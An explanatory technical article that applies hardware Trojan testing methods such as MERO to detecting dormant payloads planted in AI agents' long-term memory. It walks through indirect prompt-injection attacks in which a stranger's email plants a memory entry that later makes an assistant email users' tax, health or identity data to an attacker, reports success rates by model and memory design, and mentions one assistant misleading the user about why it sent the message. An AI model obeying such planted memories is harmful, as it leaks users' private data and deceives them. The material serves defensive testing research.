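# Testing Agent Memories for Dormant Payloads with Rare-Trigger Methods from Hardware Trojan Detection

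## What is a dormant payload, in a chip and in an agent's memory?

A dormant payload is malicious content that sits in a system without visible effect until a particular condition, its trigger, occurs. Chip engineers have studied one form of it, the hardware Trojan, since the 2000s. A hardware Trojan is a small circuit, secretly added to a chip design, that acts only under very rare internal conditions. AI agents that keep notes from one conversation to the next have a similar weakness. In an agent, the payload is a piece of stored text, and the trigger can be a subject the user brings up.

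Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, describe an attack on an email assistant. An attacker sends the user an email that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks the assistant to go through the inbox, it reads the email and saves an instruction to pass on any message about tax in its long-term memory. The user notices nothing, and weeks of ordinary sessions may follow. When the user later asks about a tax return and mentions an annual income, the assistant emails that message to the attacker.

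Piet and colleagues built a simulated assistant to measure this attack, and the attack often succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. They used five subjects as triggers: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. Each is a topic trigger, because the payload should act whenever the subject comes up, whatever words the user chooses. These subjects help the attacker by keeping the payload inactive during routine use and activating it when the user is typing information worth stealing.

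### How an agent stores and uses memories

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a model with the means to act. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The scaffolding sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and a description of the tools. The model's output is either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to search the inbox. If it is a search request, the scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this process until the model produces a reply.

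All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. A sentence in a stranger's email has much the same form as a sentence from the user, so the model can mistake it for a request. Security researchers call an attack by this route indirect prompt injection.

The model itself retains nothing when a session ends. Whatever carries over sits in a memory store, which the surrounding software maintains, and which works in three steps:

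- Writing puts text into the store, either at the user's request or automatically.
- Retrieval picks stored entries and places them in front of the model in a later session.
- Use is whatever the model then does with them, from suggesting a vegetarian recipe to sending an email.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds phases for storage, sharing between agents and deletion, but the tax case needs only the three phases above. Piet and colleagues point out that the payload has to get through all three. The attack fails if the software never stores the payload, if the software doesn't bring it back in the sensitive session, or if the model ignores it when it comes back.

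Retrieval also changes how much authority the text has. According to Piet and colleagues, stored entries typically return inside the system prompt, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than tool output. An instruction that began in a stranger's email can therefore come back with something like the developer's authority. Filters that inspect tool output miss it at that point because the email is no longer in the conversation. Lin and colleagues add that a detector that examines a single exchange cannot detect both the planting and the act, which may be days or weeks apart.

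Agents differ in what they store and how they retrieve it. Piet and colleagues tested four common designs, with the settings below.

| Design | What the agent stores | What the model sees in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation history | All past conversations, minus the oldest text once the total exceeds the model's input limit | Everything that still fits |
| Searchable chunks | Past conversations, cut into pieces of 512 characters | The 8 pieces closest in meaning to the user's current message |
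| Explicit list | Notes that the agent writes with a memory tool | The whole list |
| Extracted facts | Short facts that a second model draws from each exchange and reconciles with older ones | The 10 facts closest in meaning to the user's current message |

To find the stored pieces closest in meaning to the user's message, the software converts each piece and the message into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and compares them. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.

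The trigger depends on the memory design. With an explicit list, the model sees the planted text in every session, and the trigger is met when the model interprets the conversation as being about tax. Full history works the same way until newer text pushes the payload out of the context window. Chunks and extracted facts have to be retrieved first, so an entry about tax will probably stay in the store, unseen by the model, while the user talks about holiday plans. The conversation must be close enough to the entry for retrieval and clear enough for the model to act on it. The extracting model also rewrites what it stores, so the entry may not match any sentence in the original email.

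Commercial assistants mix these designs and keep changing them. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles memories from many past chats, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, replacing Claude's running summary of past chats with a list of short files, one per topic. Most users have had these files since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Either design could in principle hold planted entries. In the experiments of *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about the user.

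### Hardware Trojans

A digital chip is a network of logic gates, small circuits that each compute an output bit from a few input bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. Engineers call the wires between gates nets, and each net carries a 0 or a 1. A tester can set the chip's inputs and read its outputs, but most nets lie between the two. Some of these nets take one of their two values only for very unusual inputs.

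A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to this network. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) describe the two parts it usually has. The trigger is the condition that activates the Trojan, and the payload is the harm it then does. A Trojan whose trigger is always on is easier to find, so most stealthy Trojans depend on rare internal values or long sequences of events. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) list varied payloads, including one that leaks data by delaying an output signal and another that adds 1 to an output value.

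Adversaries have an opportunity to insert Trojans because several companies are involved in producing a chip. Many firms design chips and pay a separate foundry to make them. *MERO*, a 2009 paper by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues on testing for Trojans, lists the foundry, the design software and the ready-made circuit blocks bought from outside vendors as places where an adversary could tamper with a design. In the scenario of *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), the attacker is such a vendor or an outsourced design house, and the buyer receives only the finished list of gates and connections, with no trusted copy for comparison.

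Manufacturers test their chips for defects. A standard model of a defect is the stuck-at fault, in which a production flaw leaves one net permanently at 0 or 1. The tester can list all such faults, two for each net, and look for inputs that would make each one visible at an output. A small circuit with about 450 nets has some 900 of them. Defects are also accidental, so nobody has deliberately placed them where the tests are weak.

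An adversary can choose exactly those places, and has far more choices than the tester has faults. Chakraborty and colleagues counted the possibilities in c880, a benchmark circuit with 451 gates. If a trigger may use up to four nets and the payload affects one, there are roughly a billion possible triggers and a hundred billion possible Trojans. (Picking four nets out of 451 gives about 1.7 billion combinations.) No one can write a test for each of them, even in a circuit this small, and Popryho and colleagues put modern chips at tens to hundreds of millions of gates. Even when a test sets off the trigger, the effect still has to travel from the payload to an output where the tester can see it.

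The example that Chakraborty and colleagues use has three nets, *a*, *b* and *c*. The Trojan corrupts a signal *S* whenever *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 at the same moment, and leaves it alone otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these values turns up in one random input out of a hundred, and that the three are independent. All three then coincide once in a million inputs:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

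A run of 100,000 random inputs would have a slightly under one in ten chance of triggering the Trojan at least once. Each additional net in the trigger, if equally rare, makes the coincidence a hundred times rarer. None of the three values is suspicious by itself, and each occurs about a thousand times in the same run.

This is a combinational Trojan. It depends only on the values present at one moment, so a single right input is enough to activate it. A sequential Trojan also depends on earlier values. In Chakraborty and colleagues' second example, the added circuit contains a 3-bit counter that advances by one when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 at a tick of the chip's clock, and the Trojan corrupts *S* when the counter reaches a particular value. Three bits allow eight values, so a tester may have to produce the condition eight times to activate the Trojan. That number doubles with every extra bit,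 and with a 32-bit counter it could exceed four billion. *TroPUF* (2026) includes a similar counter, which sets off its payload only after prolonged use, and a trigger that requires three specific inputs in the right order and starts over after any wrong one.

The planted tax instruction is closer to the combinational kind, since it should act the first time the subject comes up. Other payloads in agent memory may not be this simple. A test that opens one fresh session per subject would miss an entry that depends on what happened in several earlier sessions, just as a single input misses a trigger that uses a counter.

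### Stored text and model weights

An attacker can also hide a conditional behaviour in the model itself. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Someone who tampers with the training can give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally except when its input has some chosen feature. NIST lists models with deliberate backdoors as a separate risk from indirect prompt injection, and the two need different remedies. A backdoor has no obvious location in the weights, and nobody can reliably find it by inspecting them. Removing it usually takes more training, and even then nobody can be certain it is gone.

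According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the dormant state of a memory payload "resides in memory rather than model parameters". Most current designs store memory as separate text entries, so an auditor with access to the store can read it line by line and delete a single entry without changing the model. The damage is also usually narrower than that from a backdoored model, which affects everyone who runs it. A private store affects only one user, although a planted entry would spread more widely in a store that many agents share.

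Users can exploit this only to a limited extent. They can inspect an explicit list, but Piet and colleagues note that users often cannot see what is in stores built on embeddings. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary shown to users may leave out details that the system can still use. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users to remove those individually. Lin and colleagues warn that even deleting the entry itself can leave copies in summaries and search indexes. They also describe a few experimental systems that store memory as arrays of numbers, and the comparison with readable text does not hold for those.

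If the entries are text, reading them may be enough for an attentive user with a short list. It works less well when the store holds thousands of fragments, or when the planted entry looks like an ordinary fact about the user, as the fabricated memories in *Hidden in Memory* are meant to. Lin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a cluster of slightly biased entries shifts an agent's behaviour although a filter would flag none of them individually. Reading an entry also doesn't show what the agent will do with it when the subject comes up, which is what matters.

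Chip testers have the same problem. They can't tell from a list of gates whether a circuit is malicious, so they drive it into its rare states on the test bench and watch the outputs. They have the advantage of a finite list of nets with two possible values each, while nobody has such a list of the subjects a person might raise with an assistant. The question is whether tests built to reach rare conditions can still find a planted memory entry before it acts on a real user's data.

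## How well do planted memories survive and fire on sensitive topics?

A tester can find a planted entry by triggering it only if the entry acts during the test. The firing rate is the probability that a stored payload acts in one session that meets its trigger. Most experiments instead report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate can be low even when every stored payload fires, because an attempt also fails if the agent never stores the payload.

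### An email assistant and five sensitive topics

Piet and colleagues tested topic triggers with an attacker who can do little more than send the user an email. The attacker can't change the assistant's software, its system prompt, the user's messages or the memory store. They assume the attacker knows how the assistant is built, since anyone can set up a similar agent and study it. The attacker can't see whether the assistant has read the email or stored anything, and only finds out that the attack worked when the user's data arrives. Earlier attacks on agent memory mostly needed more access, either to the store itself or to the agent as one of its users.

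The simulated assistant could read and search an inbox and send, answer and forward emails. For each combination of topic and memory design, an automated search refined the attacker's email on one training case. Piet and colleagues then tried the finished email on four new cases with different wording, names and details, for a total of 20 cases per memory design. In each case, the assistant read the email once, went through 100 harmless sessions, and then received a message on the sensitive topic. In a typical health message, the user lists conditions and medications and asks for help preparing for a check-up. The attack succeeded if the attacker received the user's information.

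The table gives the number of successes out of four, for Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second.

| Topic | Full history | Searchable chunks | Explicit list | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4 / 0 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Health | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Legal | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Tax | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| Identity | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
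| All 20 cases | 100% / 60% | 85% / 80% | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% |

The success rate was therefore 80–100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% for GPT-5-mini. Without any memory, it was 5% for Gemini and 0% for GPT-5-mini, so nearly all the successes depended on memory.

Piet and colleagues also ran Gemini with shorter delays, starting with no harmless sessions at all, and the payload's success rate did not fall steadily as the delay grew. The rate did vary, which they attributed mainly to the other contents of memory and their order. A payload stored for months may be as dangerous as a new one, so a tester can't skip old entries.

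Piet and colleagues also tested the emails refined against GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The emails succeeded in 70% of cases with searchable chunks, 35% with full history, 5% with the explicit list and none with extracted facts. These figures probably understate the risk to GPT-5, because the emails were not refined against it. They expected materially higher rates from a full attack but did not run one because of the cost.

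All five topics worked as triggers. Across both models and all four designs, the attack succeeded in 20 of 32 cases for identity, 21 for finance, 25 for tax, and 26 each for health and legal matters. The differences between individual cells are less meaningful than they appear. Seventeen successes in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%, and these trials are not fully independent, because the four cases in a cell all used the same email. A cell with no successes may only mean that the search produced a poor email. For example, Gemini never leaked identity data with extracted facts, but when Piet and colleagues shortened the stored entries as a defence and refined a new email, that email succeeded in two of the four identity cases.

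The payload is easy to spot once it fires, because the assistant's log contains an email to an unknown address with the user's message in it. In the one run that Piet and colleagues print in full, the assistant also told the user that it had logged the question for compliance reasons. Chip testers often have a harder time after a Trojan triggers, because its effect still has to reach an output.

The success rates don't distinguish failures to save the payload from failures to act on it. With the explicit list, GPT-5-mini leaked data in only three of 20 cases. If it rarely saved the payload, a saved payload could still be very likely to fire. If it saved the payload every time but usually ignored it, a tester might need many sessions to see the payload fire even once.

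### Storage, retrieval and use

*Hidden in Memory* measures these stages separately. In its experiments, the attacker hides text in a document that the user gives to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, such as that the user prefers a certain brand or wants exported files uploaded to a certain outside address. The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a document and an attacker's goal. In 500, the goal was to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200 it was to make an agent do something harmful.

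The first stage is storage, which the paper calls injection. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory for 99.8% of the conversational goals and 91.5% of the action goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the six models, at 64.2% and 6.5%. Rates were lower when a separate model wrote the memories, as in the extracted-facts design, falling to 75.0% and 46.5% for GPT-5.5. The separate model sees only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false memory has to appear in the reply first. Given the same conversations, five candidates for this separate model stored between 24% and 64% of the false memories.

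For the next two stages, the researchers put false memories in a store along with harmless ones and opened new sessions. Half of the requests were related to the false memory. For the action goals, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one in 94–98% of related sessions and 13–18% of unrelated ones. Once the agent had the false memory in its context, it acted on it or tried to in 60–89% of related sessions and 6–17% of unrelated ones.

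The paper describes 60–89% as the rate of harmful actions after retrieval in its abstract, but as the rate of retrieval itself in its introduction. The detailed results match the abstract only for related requests. Across both related and unrelated requests, the models acted on 33–53% of the retrieved memories.

An attack has to get through all three stages, so its success rate is a product:

attack success rate = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

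The paper calculates this for five of the models, using one fixed attack. The table below shows its results for action goals and related requests, with 100 cases per model. The last column is the firing rate, which is the attack success rate divided by the share stored.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | Attack success rate | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
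| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% | 92% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

For conversational goals, the combined rate was 41–74%. With unrelated requests it was at most 5% for either kind of goal.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why a tester should look at the last column. The attack usually fails on this model, but the model stored three false memories and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. In the larger experiment, where the researchers supplied the stored memories, retrieval was 94% and use was 60%, which makes a firing rate of about 56%. So even in the most resistant model, a false memory that gets in is more likely than not to fire when a related request arrives.

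By the time a tester receives a memory store, the attempt to store a payload in it has already succeeded or failed. A low storage rate means that fewer stores contain a payload, but it doesn't make an existing payload easier to find.

Retrieval depends on what the test conversation is about. Multiplying the rates for the last two stages of the larger experiment gives a firing rate of 56–85% for related requests and 1–2% for unrelated ones. A hundred unrelated test conversations could easily miss an entry that a single related one would probably trigger. The gap is smaller if the agent includes every memory in the model's context, as with an explicit list. Retrieval is then certain, and the firing rate for unrelated requests is 6–17%.

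Search by embedding can also narrow the gap. In stores of 40–60 memories, the software retrieved the false action memories at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests and even when it returned only five entries. This kind of search always returns the closest entries, however weak the match. The paper attributes the result to the similarity between instructions and requests given to an agent. The rate could be lower in a store with thousands of entries, where more of them would compete for those five places.

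Use is the least predictable stage, since the same model may act on a memory in one session and ignore it in the next. Except for Claude, the models rarely mentioned it when they ignored a memory. If a session shows no effect, the tester therefore can't tell whether the entry was harmless, was never retrieved, or was retrieved and ignored. A log of retrieved entries would distinguish the second possibility from the other two.

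Data theft was one of the hardest action goals to plant in memory. But once such a memory was in the agent's context, every model acted on it more often than on memories planted for any other kind of action goal, at rates from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that agents have trouble telling data theft from ordinary work with files and messages.

### Entries that fail the first time

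A stored payload that doesn't act at first remains in the store and can act later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such delayed attacks succeed. Its benchmark has 1,896 cases with simulated tools, and its triggers are everyday requests, not sensitive topics. It compares three places where planted content can survive: the conversation, the memory store, and the agent's skills, which are saved instructions for a kind of task.

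Across seven models, planted instructions succeeded on average in 27% of cases when they stayed in the conversation, 32% in memory and 39% in skills. The same models carried out a malicious instruction immediately in only 9% of cases. A model that refuses such instructions when it first reads them may still follow them later, so a test for ordinary prompt injection is a poor measure of this danger. False facts, such as a wrong product number that the agent uses for a deletion, succeeded more often than instructions in all three places, with rates of 41% in memory and 69% in the conversation.

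In the memory cases with planted instructions, the agents wrote to memory in 84% of runs and carried out the harmful action in 32%. About half of all runs therefore ended with something written to memory but no harmful action yet. For two of the models, Li and colleagues repeated the trigger in a new session for the runs in which the agent had written to memory but the attack had failed. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of stored instructions that had taken effect at least once rose from 41% to 86%.

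Two independent tries with a 41% chance each would have only a 65% chance of at least one success, so the second try must have been more likely to succeed than the first. The first try took place in the same session as the planting, while the second began with an empty conversation, so the planted text could come only from memory. That difference may explain the increase, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Either way, a tester should start each test in a new session, as a real user would after weeks of dormancy.

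Repetition did not always help this much. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the share rose from 8.5% to 18.3%, close to what two independent tries would give. For instructions stored as skills, the share rose only from 27% to 29% with Qwen3.5-Plus, and most skills that hadn't acted the first time didn't act the second time either.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

When an agent's memory stores facts extracted from text, the extraction can destroy a payload. The software may drop the trigger as irrelevant, or store it and the harmful content as two unrelated facts. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same payload hundreds of times, and removing duplicates would have stopped it.

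This protection is weak against a payload designed to get past it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store, each with 2,000 harmless entries and one planted entry. An older attack succeeded in 72% of trials on a personal assistant that stored text unchanged, but in only 2% on two of the rewriting systems and 31% on the third. The new attack succeeded in 77–95% of trials on all three systems, across personal, medical and financial assistants. It still succeeded in 90–95% after 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, during which the systems merged, updated or deleted entries. A separate benchmark with the same name, *MemPoison* (2026), includes payloads that activate only in a particular context and also reports that poisoning works across different memory systems.

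Wang and colleagues show that a payload can survive rewriting, but they don't report how often a topic sets it off. Their trigger is a short phrase chosen by the attacker, and the harm is a misleading answer, not stolen data. A test conversation about medication would not set off such an entry unless it contained the phrase.

They also tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent in which the same model writes the memories and later uses them. It succeeded in at least 96% of trials with four of the seven models, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted memory in 88% of trials in their main setup, where separate software wrote the memories and Claude only answered questions. It seems to resist mostly by refusing to store the payload, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in *Hidden in Memory*. An agent that uses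 Claude to answer but a weaker model to write its memories would lose most of that protection.

### Deployed assistants and newer models

Security researchers have shown similar attacks on real products. Piet and colleagues cite Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated lasting data theft through ChatGPT's memory in September 2024 and planted false memories in Gemini in February 2025. They also cite the security company Radware, which demonstrated ChatGPT vulnerabilities in January 2026 that extended to the user's connected data sources. The vendors soon fixed the specific weaknesses. These proofs of concept show that the attacks were possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

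*Hidden in Memory* tested some of its attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts (96%), and Kimi did so in 22. Because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the result confirms that the simulated assistants resemble the real ones, but new attacks can't be expected to succeed as often. The test measured only whether the assistants stored the memory.

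Li and colleagues tested the later stages outside a simulation, using the coding agent OpenCode with working file, database and web tools but invented data. The full attack succeeded in about 40% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and about 40% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

All of these rates come from older models. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, covers somewhat newer models and five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as its main target. But neither *MemoryDojo* nor the studies that reported these rates tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so the firing rate of a topic trigger in the strongest current models is unknown. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. When Li and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, the largest had the highest attack success rate for all three types of attack.

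## How do chip testers reach triggers that random tests miss?

A combinational hardware Trojan, unlike a planted memory, fires every time its trigger condition holds. Chip testers can therefore concentrate on producing that condition and making the Trojan's effect visible at an output.

Chakraborty and colleagues' MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence) is a standard method for producing the trigger condition. It brings every rare net to its rare value many times, without searching for particular triggers, so the values a trigger needs are likely to coincide eventually.

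### Finding the rare nets

Nets become rare because of how gates combine. An AND gate with four independent inputs, each equal to 1 half the time, outputs 1 in one random test out of 16. Feeding that output and another like it into a second AND gate gives a 1 in only one test out of 256. Jayasena and Mishra's *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* gives a similar example from a design written as code. One branch runs only when an 8-bit key equals 255, which has a probability of 0.004 if the key is random. A signal that changes only after this branch has run is even rarer.

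Exact probabilities are hard to calculate in a large circuit because many nets depend on the same inputs. Testers estimate them by simulation:

1. They apply many random test vectors to a software model of the golden design. Chakraborty and colleagues used 100,000.
2. For each net, they count how often it was 0 and how often it was 1.
3. If the smaller share is below the rareness threshold θ, they put the net on a list, together with its rare value.

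If a net was 1 for 3,000 of the 100,000 vectors, its estimated probability of being 1 is 0.03. That is below θ = 0.2, the threshold in MERO's main experiments, so the net goes on the list with 1 as its rare value. This threshold is generous, since it admits values that occur in almost one vector in five. On average, 724 of the 2,857 nets in the test circuits qualified. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that conventional tests will catch a Trojan whose trigger uses more common values.

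A net that never took one of its values during the simulation may be a constant, which is useless to an attacker, or the simulation may have been too short to show a very rare value. Jayasena and Mishra therefore trace how data moves through the design and remove only the nets that get their value from a constant. They also make each simulation long enough for an input to pass through the circuit, which takes 21 clock cycles in their example of an encryption circuit.

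The list narrows the search, but far too many combinations remain. Even the small c880 allows about a billion triggers. In the larger c7552, 1,101 nets are rare at θ = 0.2, and there are about 61 billion ways to pick four of them. *On the Limitations of Logic Testing for Detecting Hardware Trojans Horses* (Flottes, Dupuis and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2008 method that selected likely triggers and likely payload locations, then looked for a test for every pair. That works when the list of pairs is short. MERO instead sets a target for each rare net, so c7552 has only 1,101 targets.

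### Repeated hits and the MERO algorithm

The idea of repetition comes from testing for manufacturing defects. *Definitions of the Numbers of Detections of Target Faults and their Effectiveness*, by Pomeranz and Reddy, defines an n-detection test set as one in which *n* different tests detect each fault on the tester's list. If fewer than *n* tests can detect a fault, the set must include all of them. Each additional test puts the rest of the circuit in a different state, which may expose a defect that is not on the list.

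Pomeranz and Reddy checked this with bridging faults, in which two wires are accidentally connected. For a small circuit called alu1, a set of 30 tests detected each listed fault once and caught 97.45% of the bridging faults. When each listed fault had to be detected three times, the set grew to 96 tests and caught 99.15%.

They also warn against counting tests separately when they differ only in irrelevant inputs. Suppose the vectors 00000 and 00011 both detect a fault, and the last two inputs have no influence on it. Under their stricter definition, these count as one detection. A Trojan tester has more reason to keep both, since an input that doesn't affect one rare net may control another net in the same trigger. MERO counts every vector that produces the rare value.

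The algorithm starts with the circuit's list of gates and connections, the list of rare nets, a pool of random vectors and the number *N*. It then works as follows:

1. Simulate each random vector and count how many rare nets it brings to their rare values.
2. Sort the vectors, with the highest counts first.
3. Take the first vector and flip its first bit. If the count goes up, keep the flip, and otherwise undo it. Do the same for each of the other bits.
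4. Add the resulting vector to the test set if it hits at least one rare net that still has fewer than *N* hits, and update the totals.
5. Continue with the next vector until every rare net has at least *N* hits.

In steps 3 and 4, nets that already have *N* hits no longer count, so the search shifts towards nets that need more hits. The algorithm in Chakraborty and colleagues' conference slides may flip one or two bits at a time.

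An invented circuit with six inputs and two rare nets shows how the flips help. Net A is 1 only when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, and net B is 1 only when inputs 3, 4 and 5 are all 1, so a random vector has a 1/8 chance of hitting each net. The random vector 111100 hits A but not B. Flipping any of the first three bits would lose A, and flipping the fourth or sixth would gain nothing. Flipping the fifth gives 111110, which hits both nets, so the algorithm keeps that change.

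Only one random vector in 32 would trigger a Trojan that needs A = 1 and B = 1, but MERO has reached that condition by flipping a single bit, without using any information about the Trojan. MERO selects vectors that set more rare nets to their rare values, so those values occur together more often than they would by chance.

However, MERO can find only coincidences that are close to its starting vectors. If B needed two more bits to change, neither flip alone would raise the count, so the version that flips one bit at a time would undo both. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues list this narrow search among MERO's weaknesses in *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Genetic Algorithm*. MERO can also run out of random vectors before every net has been hit *N* times. When Jayasena and Mishra ran it on an encryption module with *N* = 1,000, it hit some rare nets far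 more often than necessary but never hit the rarest ones.

### How many activations to expect

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with a short calculation. Suppose a trigger needs rare values on *q* nets, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_q, and that the first net is the rarest. A test set of *T* vectors is expected to hit that net *T*·*p*₁ times. For this to be at least *N*, the test set needs at least *N*/*p*₁ vectors. Its actual length can be written as

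T = c · N / p₁

where *c* is 1 for the shortest set that is expected to reach the target, and larger for longer sets. If the nets are independent, the probability that all the rare values occur together is the product of the individual probabilities. Multiplying it by the number of vectors gives *S*, the expected number of times the Trojan is triggered:

S = T · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_q = c · N · p₂ · … · p_q

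The first probability cancels out because a rarer first net also requires a longer test set. Doubling *N* doubles *S*, which is the reason to hit each net many times.

Take four independent nets with a probability of 0.2 each, *N* = 1,000 and *c* = 1. The test set needs 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 vectors. All four rare values coincide with a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so

S = 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8

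If the expected number of activations, *S*, is eight, the chance of having none is about one in 3,000. Chakraborty and colleagues set *S* ≥ 1 as the condition for triggering the Trojan at least once, but at *S* = 1 there is still a 37% chance that it never triggers. A trigger made of four nets, each with a probability of 0.1, would give *S* = 1. Each additional net with a probability of 0.2 divides *S* by five, which is consistent with the fall in MERO's coverage as triggers get larger.

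Nets in a circuit are rarely independent. Two nets that share inputs may take their rare values together more often than the product of their separate probabilities, as in the six-input example, where the product is 1/64 and the true probability is 1/32. Other pairs can never take their rare values together. When nets are dependent, Chakraborty and colleagues replace the product with the true probability *p*_j that all the rare values occur together, which gives *S* = *c*·*N*·*p*_j/*p*₁. They expect *S* to decrease with the number of nets in much the same way as it does for independent nets.

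The formula also assumes the vectors are random, and if they were, MERO would have no advantage over a longer random test. A run of 100,000 random vectors would trigger the example Trojan about 160 times. Any improvement in coverage must come from the bit flips, which the formula leaves out. The flips bring the rarest nets to their rare values more often than random vectors do, and they tend to produce vectors that hit several rare nets at once.

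### Estimating coverage from a sample

Chakraborty and colleagues estimate coverage from a random sample of Trojans, 100,000 for each purely combinational circuit. Each Trojan has *q* trigger nets, picked at random from the rare nets, and one randomly chosen payload net. A commercial test-generation program then looks for an input that satisfies each trigger. If no such input exists, the Trojan could never act, so they discard it.

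Testers simulate the test set on the remaining Trojans. Trigger coverage is the share of these Trojans that at least one test vector activates. Trojan coverage is the share whose activation by a test vector makes at least one output differ from the golden design's.

Trojan coverage can never exceed trigger coverage, because a Trojan must be active before its effect can be visible. It is usually lower because the circuit can block the effect before it reaches an output. Suppose the payload changes a net from 0 to 1, and that net feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0. The gate's output is 0 either way, so the change goes no further through that gate. Saha and colleagues criticize MERO for ignoring this problem, because it chooses vectors only by counting rare values.

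Chakraborty and colleagues suggested two remedies and tried both on c432, a small interrupt controller. One is to keep a bit flip if it increases the number of rare nets hit plus the number of nets whose values can be observed at an output. This improved Trojan coverage by 6.5% with almost no loss of trigger coverage. The other is to add test points, which are extra connections that let a tester read internal nets directly. Adding five test points improved coverage by about 4%.

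For circuits with storage elements, the estimates assume full scan. Flottes and colleagues explain that a scan design can link the storage elements into a chain during testing. The tester shifts in any internal state, lets the circuit run, and shifts the new state out. A test can then set and read stored bits almost as if they were ordinary inputs and outputs. Without scan, a tester might need a long sequence of inputs to reach the right starting state.

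In two circuits, the estimates barely changed when the sample grew beyond 100,000, but they depend on how many Trojans survive the check for impossible triggers. For the three circuits with storage elements, Chakraborty and colleagues drew only 10,000, and the published percentages suggest that very few four-net triggers survived. All the figures for the circuit s13207 are whole eighteenths, such as 94.44% (17 of 18) and 88.89% (16 of 18). The figures for s15850 fit a total of 79, and those for s35932 fit 156. If only 18 Trojans survived for s13207, the difference between MERO and random testing on that circuit is a single Trojan.

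### MERO compared with random vectors and defect tests

On eight benchmark circuits, Chakraborty and colleagues compared MERO with 100,000 random vectors and with a standard set of defect tests for stuck-at faults. The table shows the results for four-net triggers, with *N* = 1,000 and θ = 0.2. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages for defect tests, random vectors and MERO, in that order. Circuits whose names begin with *s* have storage elements.

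| Circuit | Rare nets / all nets | Vectors in MERO's set | Trigger coverage (%) | Trojan coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 297 / 1,010 | 8,254 | 30.7 / 92.6 / 99.9 | 10.5 / 30.3 / 90.2 |
| c3540 | 580 / 1,184 | 14,947 | 16.1 / 90.5 / 87.3 | 8.8 / 69.5 / 64.9 |
| c5315 | 817 / 2,485 | 10,276 | 19.8 / 98.1 / 99.1 | 8.8 / 79.2 / 78.8 |
| c6288 | 199 / 2,448 | 5,014 | 3.3 / 99.9 / 92.5 | 2.9 / 97.8 / 89.9 |
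| c7552 | 1,101 / 3,720 | 12,603 | 20.1 / 91.8 / 95.0 | 11.7 / 83.5 / 84.5 |
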